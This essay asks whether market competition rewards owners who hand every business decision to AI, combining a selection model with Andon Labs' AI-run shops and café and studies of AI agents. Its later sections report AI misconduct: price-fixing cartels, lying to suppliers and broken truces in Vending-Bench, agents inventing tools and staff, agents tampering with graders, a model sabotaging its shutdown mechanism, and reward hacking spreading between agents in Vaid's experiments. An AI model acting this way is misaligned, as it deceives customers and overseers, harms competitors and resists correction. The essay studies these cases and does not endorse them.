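# When competition would not reward handing all business decisions to AI

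## The argument that markets favour owners who hand over every decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer customers, set prices and, in a few small trials, run whole shops. As they improve, business owners can hand them more decisions, and eventually perhaps all of them. A common argument holds that competition will push owners to do this even if they would rather not. On this view, businesses that let AI decide everything will outgrow those whose owners keep deciding, and people will gradually stop directing the economy without anyone having chosen that outcome. The argument may be right, but it depends on handing over everything being more profitable than keeping some decisions. Several things could make that untrue: disloyal or unreliable AI agents, errors that many AI managers make together, liability and regulation, and customers who pay more for human involvement.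 Some owners also have profits that are protected from competition, which may let them ignore the pressure altogether.

### Tools, tasks and full delegation

"Delegate" can mean very different things. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to forecast next month's sales, and then decides what to order, is using a tool. An owner who lets software place the orders within a budget has handed over a task. Under *full delegation*, an owner lets AI make all the decisions of a business, including its strategy, and keeps only the title and the income. The AI picks the products, suppliers and prices, and decides when to borrow and when to leave a market. A *human-directed owner* still makes the decisions that matter, personally or through human managers, whatever AI tools the business uses. A firm could automate nearly all of its labour and still be human-directed.

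*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts AI agents (programs that carry out many-step work on their own) by the role they leave to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver steps in when the agent fails, reaches a risky choice or needs consent. An observer can only read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off switch. An owner who hands every business decision to AI becomes an observer. Approvers can also lose control in practice, because people who approve many requests may stop reading them. Human control is then nominal, since the AI makes the decisions and a human only signs them off.

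Writers on business disagree about how much owners could delegate to AI. In the "autonomous business model" described in *AI is the Strategy* (2025), humans keep strategic oversight. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a law paper, says that owners could hand even big-picture monitoring to machines, and that automation without any human oversight may become efficient and common in some fields.

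### The argument and the first reply

This reasoning predates AI. In the early 1950s the economists Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman answered critics who doubted that real managers could calculate how to maximise profit. They replied that managers did not need to, because firms that happened to act like profit maximisers would gain resources and expand, while the rest would shrink. Blume and Easley (2008) trace this history and the objections to it in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. Below, *selection* means the process by which capital and market share move towards the owners whose businesses grow faster.

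Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues more broadly that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of resources, so a company that insists on strict human oversight would probably fall behind one that gives it up. A company can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it around the clock, while each human expert takes years to train, which gives investors a reason to move capital towards AI-driven firms. Regulation may add to the advantage, since employers of people face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions that have few equivalents for AI. Finally, firms and workers who expect automation stop investing in human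 skill, so human work gets worse even before AI replaces it.

In the same paper, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that rules requiring human oversight would hold. The more value such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and countries that decline to adopt it may end up with the most powerful economies. The authors therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. They say that human oversight would "likely" put a company at a significant disadvantage, but they don't measure that disadvantage or the costs of doing without oversight.

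The first reply is that human owners stay informed and can change course. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay on the paper, argues that an owner could let AI make as much money as possible with no oversight and still own the capital and the income. Competition would then push people out of making decisions but not out of ownership. The essay adds that if AI systems are truthful and do what their owners want, they will warn owners in time that their present course ends badly. The people who control the leading companies and states are also few enough that they might agree to stop. According to the essay, the paper is too abstract to show how strong the pressure to compete is compared with these people's interest in keeping control.

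A co-author of the paper replied beneath the essay that formal power need not remain real power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the name of the king, who once had a large say in how much it took and where the money went, and now has almost none. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers by quiet drift, since one was executed and another deposed. Both have a point, but neither addresses the commercial question of what an owner may lose by taking decisions back. If full delegation adds five percentage points a year to growth, a well-informed owner who resumes control knowingly gives up those five points. If full delegation loses money, the owner will take control back anyway. The reply shows that human direction remains possible, but what an owner gives up for it depends on the difference in growth.

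### A model of selection

A small model makes the dependence exact. Let x be the share of capital that belongs to fully delegating owners, and 1 − x the share that belongs to human-directed owners. Let s be the *growth gap*, the yearly growth rate of the delegators' capital minus that of the human-directed owners' capital. If both groups grow at steady compound rates, the ratio of their capital, x/(1 − x), itself grows at the rate s. Hence:

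ln(x/(1 − x)) rises by s each year.

Suppose delegators begin with 1% of capital. The ratio of their capital to everyone else's is then 1 to 99, and its natural logarithm is about −4.6. When they hold half of all capital, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is zero, so selection has to raise the logarithm by about 4.6. With a gap of 5 points (s = 0.05), that takes 4.6/0.05, or about 92 years. With a gap of 20 points, it takes about 23 years.

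| Growth gap | Years to half of capital, from 1% | Years to half, from 10% | Share after 30 years, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 23 | 11 | 80% |
| 5 points | 92 | 44 | 4.3% |
| 1 point | 460 | 220 | 1.3% |
| −5 points | never | never | 0.2% |

The sign of s determines who wins eventually, but if s is small, no one alive today will see the outcome. Even a steady advantage of one percentage point, which most investors would welcome, barely changes the shares within a generation.

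These figures measure selection alone, assuming that no owner ever changes approach. Real owners can copy a rival who is growing faster, and outside investors can move their money, and either would speed up the shift. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical model of firms that combine people and machines, shows that the shift can be gradual or sudden. Where firms mix the two, the human share can fall gradually inside each firm. Where every firm is already either all-human or all-machine, a further improvement in AI can suddenly wipe out the human-only firms. The years in the table are therefore a poor forecast, but they are useful for checking any claim that a small advantage must soon lead to dominance.

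Better decisions also need not make an owner's capital grow faster, because owners choose how much of their income to reinvest. Blume and Easley model traders who bet on uncertain events. A trader's long-run fate depends on the logarithm of the fraction of wealth the trader saves each period, minus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs, and the trader with the highest total takes over the market. Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin. One knows that it is fair and saves 95% of wealth each period, while the other wrongly puts the chance of heads at 60% and saves 97%. The penalty for the mistake is about 0.020 per period and the advantage from saving more is about 0.021, so the mistaken trader slowly takes over. An owner who keeps decisions in human hands could survive in the same way by spending less of the proceeds, even if those decisions are somewhat worse than an AI's. This result requires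 that people can trade claims on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006) prove in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that where some of those markets are missing, selection need not favour accurate beliefs at all.

The advantage s does not have to stay constant either. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, studies disciplined and impulsive traders with the same growth equation, but lets each group's advantage depend on how common the other is. If a group's advantage shrinks as the group grows, the market can settle at a stable mix of the two. If the advantage increases as the group grows, there can be a tipping point, and which group takes over the whole market depends on which side of that point the market starts.

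The advantage of delegating could plausibly shrink or grow as more owners delegate. Suppose the gap in returns between delegators and other owners is 5 points while delegators are rare, and falls by one point for every tenth of all capital they gain, perhaps because their AI managers crowd into the same strategies or because customers pay more for human direction as it becomes scarce. The gap then closes when delegators hold half of all capital, and they stop gaining share. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an imagined scenario with the opposite pattern, in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because human-managed suppliers need hours or days to produce a quote. Each new delegator would then make delegation more profitable for the rest.

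### What the growth gap contains

The forces that could break the competitive argument enter the model as parts of s, each measured in points of yearly growth:

s = cost savings + better decisions − losses from disloyal or faulty agents − joint failures − expected liability − human premium forgone.

*Cost savings* are the salaries and delays an owner avoids by not employing human managers. *Better decisions* covers what AI adds in judgement and speed, and is negative if AI decides worse. *Agent losses* include mistakes and the principal-agent problem, which is the loss that arises when someone acting for an owner has different aims and cannot be fully monitored. *Expected liability* is the chance that the business must pay for harm its AI causes, multiplied by the amount, plus the cost of insurance and of complying with rules aimed at unsupervised AI. The *human premium* is the extra amount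 buyers pay because they know a human made or directed the product.

Only the difference from a human-directed rival counts. Human managers also steal, make mistakes and get their employers sued, so losses from AI agents lower s only to the extent that they exceed losses from human managers. The rival can also use AI tools and get some of the same savings. The first two terms should therefore include only what the owner gains by handing over the decisions that the rival leaves to people, which may be much less than the total benefit of AI to the business.

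Joint failures need a separate term because they reduce compound growth more than scattered failures do, even when each owner's chance of failure is the same. For example, a failure might destroy 90% of a delegating business and strike each such business once in 20 years on average. If the failures happen at different times, delegators as a group lose about 4.5% of their capital each year, which lowers their growth by 4.6 points. If one shared fault strikes them all in the same year, the group keeps only a tenth of its capital each time, which lowers its long-run growth by (ln 10)/20, or 11.5 points a year. Delegators who would otherwise grow 8 points a year faster than other owners would therefore still grow faster with scattered failures, but slower with simultaneous ones.

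In an invented example, cost savings add 3 points and better decisions add 4, while agent losses subtract 2 points and joint failures, liability and the forgone premium subtract 1 point each. The gap is 2 points, so delegators who start from 1% need about 230 years to reach half. If AI improves until better decisions add 8 points and agent losses subtract only half a point, with everything else unchanged, the gap rises to 7.5 points and the time to reach half falls to about 61 years.

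A *rent*, which is profit above what a competitive market would allow, works differently from all of these. It can come, for example, from a monopoly, a licence or a protected territory. An owner with an exclusive territory earns the rent under either human direction or full delegation, so it cancels out of the comparison and does not change the sign of s. But it can cover the earnings the owner gives up by not delegating. Friedman made an exception of this kind in his original argument, where a firm that fails to maximise returns survives only if it receives resources from outside. A sheltered owner can keep directing the business for decades even when delegation would earn more, as some car dealers and family firms may be able to do. The owner's share of all capital still shrinks if unprotected owners who delegate grow faster elsewhere.

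### An experiment with a market of AI agents

There is little evidence so far on selection among AI agents, but one laboratory study demonstrates it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that used the same large language model (LLM) and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and the experimenters replaced each one with a new agent that had a reworded copy of a highly profitable survivor's instructions. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds.

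One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other ignored mistakes and charged one unit for each token, or fragment of text, that an agent wrote. At the start, the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either market. Over ten runs of each, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors and fell from 37% to 10% in the one that charged for text. The second market didn't reward wrong answers, but it favoured agents that wrote little, and these tended to be wrong because writing out the steps helps a model get the sum right.

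In a third set of runs, the experimenters removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, a change too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The rewording process itself may therefore have contributed to the rise in the first market, but it cannot explain the collapse in the second. The payment rule determined which agents spread. This matters for the competitive argument because markets could select opposite kinds of AI manager from the same starting population, depending on whether owners pay for their AI's errors. However, the study does not estimate s, and its agents did arithmetic, never traded with one another, and faced no human-run competitor.

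*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) adds trade, so some participants can refuse to deal with others. In its simulation, 100 AI-run farms must trade with each other to make beer, which they either send to humans or invest in expansion. Farms that send more expand less, so selection works against them. When the farms began with only an instruction to send at least half to humans, 14% of all the beer reached humans over 100 rounds. Adding a rule to reject partners who would not commit to sharing raised that to 22%, and a further rule to reject partners who lacked such a rule themselves raised it to 27%. The strictest version also cut total output by nearly a quarter, because so many trades fell through. In all three versions, the share reaching humans had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. Owners who keep humans in charge of decisions might likewise slow the spread of delegation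 by boycotting owners who delegate, though they would lose some trade themselves. The parallel is loose because Chassang's farms are all run by AI, and selection acts on how much they give away rather than on who makes the decisions.

### Three questions for every case

The cases that follow range from vending machines to driverless taxis. Few give a value for s, but they can still provide evidence about its parts. The same three questions apply to each case.

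The force must make full delegation less profitable, so the owner who delegated must lose more than a human-directed rival would have lost in the same position. A scandal or an embarrassing failure is not enough by itself. Harm to customers or the public does not change s until a court, a regulator or a lost sale makes the owner bear the loss.

Even when handing decisions to AI causes losses, competition may not reward owners for putting humans in charge. An owner whose AI manager cheats might hire a human, or might install a second AI to audit the first. An owner worried about AI systems failing together could buy from several suppliers. A second AI or a mix of suppliers removes the loss without putting a human in charge. Competition favours human direction only where a human decision-maker is the cheapest remedy, or where the buyer or the law insists on one. Where the buyer or the law insists,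 a human who merely signs may be enough.

Losses from faulty agents give owners a reason to keep some decisions for themselves. That reason should weaken if agents become more reliable, although more capable agents may also be harder to monitor. A buyer's preference for human work, or a legal duty to appoint a human director, could remain even if AI does the job well. But tastes can change and the legislature can repeal the duty, and owners stand to make more money from repeal as AI improves.

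## Shops and a café managed by AI agents

Some of the businesses that have come closest to full delegation are very small: vending machines in offices, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave when they run organisations, set them all up. It worked with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on the best-known vending machines. All of these businesses have lost money at some point, and the shop and the café were still unprofitable in the autumn of 2026. Whether these losses count against the competitive argument depends on their cause. Better models may soon prevent losses that happened because the agents forgot things, but a human manager would also have lost money if the rent was too high.

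### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, which lasted about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator in the company's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who were Anthropic staff. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. Andon's employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

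The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. When tungsten cubes became popular in the office, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Customers also talked it into handing out discount codes. When one pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discounts, then brought them back within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run vending machines, but expected better tools and models to fix most of the mistakes. It added that an AI manager does not have to be perfect, only competitive with a human at a lower cost.

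Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven other machines, in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The agents, which ran on six different models, had made over $14,000 in total sales, but none had earned a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in. One agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including $50 of store credit and a Tesla Cybertruck. It calculated that the orders would cost about $493,000 to fill, against $40 of revenue, then asked Andon for guidance and cancelled them. An owner who had handed over every decision would have had no one on hand to answer, so the agents would probably have lost more on their own than was recorded.

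Anthropic's follow-up report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent, Claudius, ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius also gained a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and it had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Humans still approved every purchase, because Anthropic never gave the agent a way to pay.

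In the second phase, Anthropic also appointed an AI "CEO" to supervise Claudius by setting targets and approving financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of the CEO, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The product research tools and the rule to use them helped more. Much of the improvement so came from ordinary business software and a checklist, which give human-directed owners no advantage.

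Humans were still useful when something unusual came up. The agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered a member of staff $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge. It also announced that another employee had been elected chief executive, though it had no evidence of a vote. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that when Anthropic lent a machine to *The Wall Street Journal*, reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. Most shoppers would not try so hard, but a larger business would attract professional fraudsters.

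### Andon Market

In San Francisco, Andon gave an agent called Luna far more money and a street-front shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The shop opened in April 2026, selling books, candles, games and snacks. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

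AI agents make nearly all the daily decisions in Andon's businesses, but humans still make strategic ones, although Fortune (2026) quotes co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying the businesses have no human "decision-makers". According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day without human input but takes broken tools and "strategic uncertainties" to a human board. Andon itself chose to open a shop, picked the premises, legally employs the staff and decides which model manages the shop.

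The best figures come from Petersson's (2026) talk *Vending-Bench*. From 4 March to 22 June, the shop took in $17,194 from 512 sales, and its balance fell to $66,612. Luna's tokens cost Andon $15,744 over the same period. The average sale was about $34, and the tokens cost about $31 per sale, before any rent, stock or wages. At that rate, the tokens would cost about $52,000 a year, a good part of a human manager's salary. If all the revenue came in after the April opening, the shop took in roughly $240 a day. Luna had estimated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

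By September the balance was down to $60,000 and revenue was far below the token bill, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes at length. The balance had dropped by only about $6,600 since June, less than one month's rent, so it probably leaves out some costs. If it does, the real loss is larger than the $40,000 calculated from it.

Accounts differed about who was in charge. The SFGate reporter, who had to buy a soda from Luna by telephone while a clerk stood at the counter, wrote that humans still had to rubber-stamp the agent's decisions. The clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignored Luna's orders, such as when they would have left the sales floor empty. Luna also kept asking him to pick up a loose coaster that was really a built-in electrical cover. Still, he called it a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.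 If he is right about who runs the shop, the AI's control can be nominal too, and the staff deserve some of the credit and blame for the results.

In August, Luna decided to fire an employee, a decision many managers would find hard. According to SFGate, the employee had come late, left the post and charged snacks to the shop's card. Barmann (2026) reported the dismissal in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* and complained that the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon. If so, part of what Andon gets for its money is publicity, which doesn't appear in the shop's accounts.

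### The Stockholm café

The café opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026), Mona managed orders, finances and supplier contracts, set the menu, hired staff and applied for permits. It worked in cycles of about 30 minutes, so it was usually inactive when a customer walked in. Human baristas made and served the coffee.

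Mona started with a little over $21,000. By the time The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) covered the café in May, it had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of the budget left. Much of the roughly $16,000 spent went on one-off setup costs that any new café would have. Mona's ordering was harder to excuse. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame.

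Later accounts separate setup costs from operating results. Petersson showed that Gemini had spent about $15,000 with suppliers in two months and earned about $9,000, a loss of $6,000 before fixed costs. Andon then replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the results improved modestly. Petersson warned against reading much into this because the two models had managed the café under different conditions, with newspaper coverage bringing in curious customers during Gemini's time.

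The improvement did not make the café profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. By then Mona ran on a newer OpenAI model. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the same month, one reason was that Mona had stopped ordering fresh food in the summer after noticing that unsold pastries were going to waste. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left. Customers could call Mona on a wall telephone to complain, but the phone kept repeating the opening hours.

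### Memory, gullibility and judgement

Several of the early failures were memory problems. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a shop's history soon exceeds that limit. Claudius forgot its decision to stop discounts, sold goods for less than it had paid, and once insisted that it had discussed restocking with an Andon employee who did not exist. In the second phase, a database and visible purchase costs fixed much of this. Some memory problems may have persisted under Gemini in Stockholm, where PC Gamer reported that the agent constantly got the bread order wrong.

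How easily customers can fool the agent seems to depend heavily on which model the owner picks. In the spring of 2026, a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, and Gemini explained how to get the barista to apply it. Petersson said GPT-5.5 was much harder to fool but could be too suspicious. It turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free, a deal Petersson thought might have been worth making.

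Andon also runs radio stations with AI hosts. After a Gemini host played a marching song associated with the Nazi army at a listener's request, Andon copied the station's history into a simulation and repeated the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. An owner whose AI manager is too easily persuaded can therefore switch to another model at little cost and keep delegating.

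Errors of judgement have lasted longer. When Andon asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, the agent looked at past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because there had been no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. The decision about pastries was a similar mistake. Mona counted the food it threw away but not the customers it turned away, because a lost sale leaves no record. In both cases the agent relied on data produced by its own earlier choices and did not experiment. One of the radio hosts also had trouble with longer-term planning. It spent its income on new songs almost as soon as the money arrived, and a business that never invests will not grow, even if it makes good daily decisions.

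These mistakes give human direction an advantage, at least for now. The café already pays a barista who hears what customers ask for, and letting that person order a tray of buns would cost almost nothing. The advantage may not last, because Andon could tell the agent to ask the baristas every week, or to open an hour earlier for a month and count the sales. A future model might do either without being told.

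### Scores and misconduct in Vending-Bench

Comparing models in real shops is slow and expensive, so Andon also tests them in a simulation called Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year, choosing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers by email. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

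In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into just over $8,000 on average, and Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500, Futurism reported. By mid-year, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, followed by the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The trend Petersson fitted to the best Western scores rises by about $800 a month.

How the models compare with humans depends on the measure. On the original Vending-Bench, according to Aigazine, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking finished above the human baseline. For version 2, Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly eight times the February record, though this figure does not come from a person playing the game. If the record kept rising by $800 a month, models would need almost six years from February to reach $63,000, but AI progress seldom follows a straight line for so long.

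Newer models have not always done better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.7. Petersson linked the decline to Anthropic's decision to drop a part of the training that taught business skills. Some of AI's weaknesses may therefore last because developers have reasons to leave them in place.

One such reason is how the best scorers earned their money. Andon instructs the agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, but does not suggest breaking the law. In the competitive version, where several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. It also lied to a supplier about a rival's lower quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock.

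Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, and it paid only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate US antitrust law but later moved towards similar arrangements.

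An owner may not mind this misconduct, because the agents cheated suppliers, customers and competitors, and the owner received the money. The cheating therefore widened the growth gap in favour of delegation, at least in a simulation without courts. Agents that cheat the owner are a separate problem. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that behaved better and earned less. Owners who choose an AI by its balance would reject that model, much as the laboratory market that charged agents for text favoured agents that made arithmetic mistakes.

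It is unclear how far the same agents would go in a real business. Opus 4.8 turned down one price-fixing deal because it was "probably against the rules", and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customer was only part of a simulation. On the real vending machines of 2025, Andon mostly saw a different kind of dishonesty, in which agents made things up to please customers. One described a purchasing tool it did not have, and another named four members of a nonexistent pricing team. Those models were older and their training had made them eager to please, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a more commercial successor would act.

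### No human-run shop to compare

Petersson is optimistic despite the losses. He said in June 2026 that a human could hardly run the vending machines better, and he expects companies without staff to undercut established ones. The machines' history gives him some support, since they did badly at first, became workable about six months later, and eventually seemed so easy to run that Andon moved on to the café. But his view of the machines is hard to reconcile with Andon's estimate that a skilled human could make $63,000 in the simulation. Perhaps an office fridge leaves so little room for clever planning that a merely adequate manager earns most of the available profit.

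Undercutting rivals is harder, since the AI must cost less than the people it replaces. The AI at Andon Market does not clearly cost less, and the shop still pays its clerks. But the token bill need not rise in proportion to sales. A shop that sold ten times as much might need only somewhat more management, so the AI could become much cheaper than a human manager per dollar of sales. These trials therefore provide little evidence about larger firms, where the saving would matter most.

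These cases also can't show how much worse the agents did than people would have done, because Andon has not opened a second shop on the same street with the same $100,000 and a human manager who uses Claude as a tool. That manager would have paid the same $7,500 a month in rent and might also have found that passers-by did not want candles and board games.

The founders were also not trying very hard to make money. They told Observer that they wanted to find out what an AI manager can handle, and in a blog post they denied any plan to open a chain. An owner who needed the income would probably have closed the café or overruled the decision on pastries by the end of the summer. The models also kept changing. Three versions of Claude managed the San Francisco shop in less than four months, so its financial results do not show how well any one version performed, and Anthropic had released Opus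 5 by August.

In September 2026 Andon announced Pion, an agent that it says can run any company autonomously, with access to email, telephone, banking and a web browser. Slashdot reports that Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and that Andon hopes to learn from many more businesses than it could run itself. More businesses would help to separate the agent's mistakes from the effects of bad luck and a poor location. To measure the growth gap, however, some owners would have to start with the same money and AI tools but make the decisions themselves.

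## AI agents that do not serve their owner: cheating and withheld effort

When an agent cheats its owner or quietly does less than it could, the owner pays for work that is missing or fake. This lowers the growth gap, unlike the price-fixing in Andon's simulations. Economists have studied this risk in human managers for half a century. Much of what they found also applies to AI, but owners test, deter and replace AI agents differently from human managers.

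### Why agents stray

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) begins with a person who owns all of a business and manages it. If this owner spends $1,000 of the firm's money on a grander office, the owner's wealth falls by $1,000. After selling 90% of the shares, the owner bears only $100 of the cost but still enjoys the office, and so will tend to spend more on such things. Jensen and Meckling called the resulting losses agency costs. They include what owners spend on watching managers, what managers spend on proving their honesty, and whatever loss remains. Some loss always remains because, beyond a certain point, preventing disloyalty costs more than tolerating it.

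A second problem is that owners can't measure everything they want. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result that strong rewards for one measurable task can draw effort away from other valuable tasks. For example, a sales manager on commission may neglect customers who have already paid. The owner can replace the manager's commission with a flat salary, but with an AI the problem may have arisen before the owner started using it, since developers train models partly on tasks that a computer can grade. In a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 agents received cybersecurity tasks. According to an investigation the paper cites, much of the agents' activity went instead into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

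### What changes when the agent is an AI

An AI agent may pursue something other than its owner's profit, even though it has no use for perks such as a grand office. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares an AI's training to an incomplete contract. No developer can specify the right behaviour for every situation, so nobody can be sure what the trained agent is optimising. The shop agent that kept handing out discounts was probably trying to please whoever was talking to it.

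Pay and the threat of dismissal also control AI agents less well than human managers. A human manager who steals risks a career and perhaps prison. An owner can switch an AI agent off, but the next copy of the same model will behave the same way, and the threat of shutdown may lead the agent to resist. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged the mechanism for shutting it down. The company that sells the model does care about losing customers, so an owner has to direct any threat to leave at that company.

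Copies of an AI agent share its flaws, so one bad habit can affect every branch of a business at once. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehaviour developed during a task may be correlated across copies, and that individually safe agents may not be safe as a group. But copying also makes an agent easier to test. Andon put the same request to each of its radio models 25 times, which no employer can do with a job applicant. An owner can also have a second AI read every order and email, whereas a human auditor would read a sample.

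### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents a programming problem with a faulty test. One of the expected answers was wrong, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or tailor code to them, and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Vaid ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance, with 20,111 agents from six models. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

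Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without that sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A business owner could easily write a sentence like that without meaning to encourage cheating.

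Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats on view:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

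Some agents copied cheats that had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that even a rejected cheat shows them a method that passes.

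The cheating carried over to new work, but only in some conditions. When agents started a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid did not choose which agents would have a cheating neighbour, except by planting the one cheater in each network. When the networks worked on the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

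Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. With one cheater among six teammates, and when the cheat was not labeled as one, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

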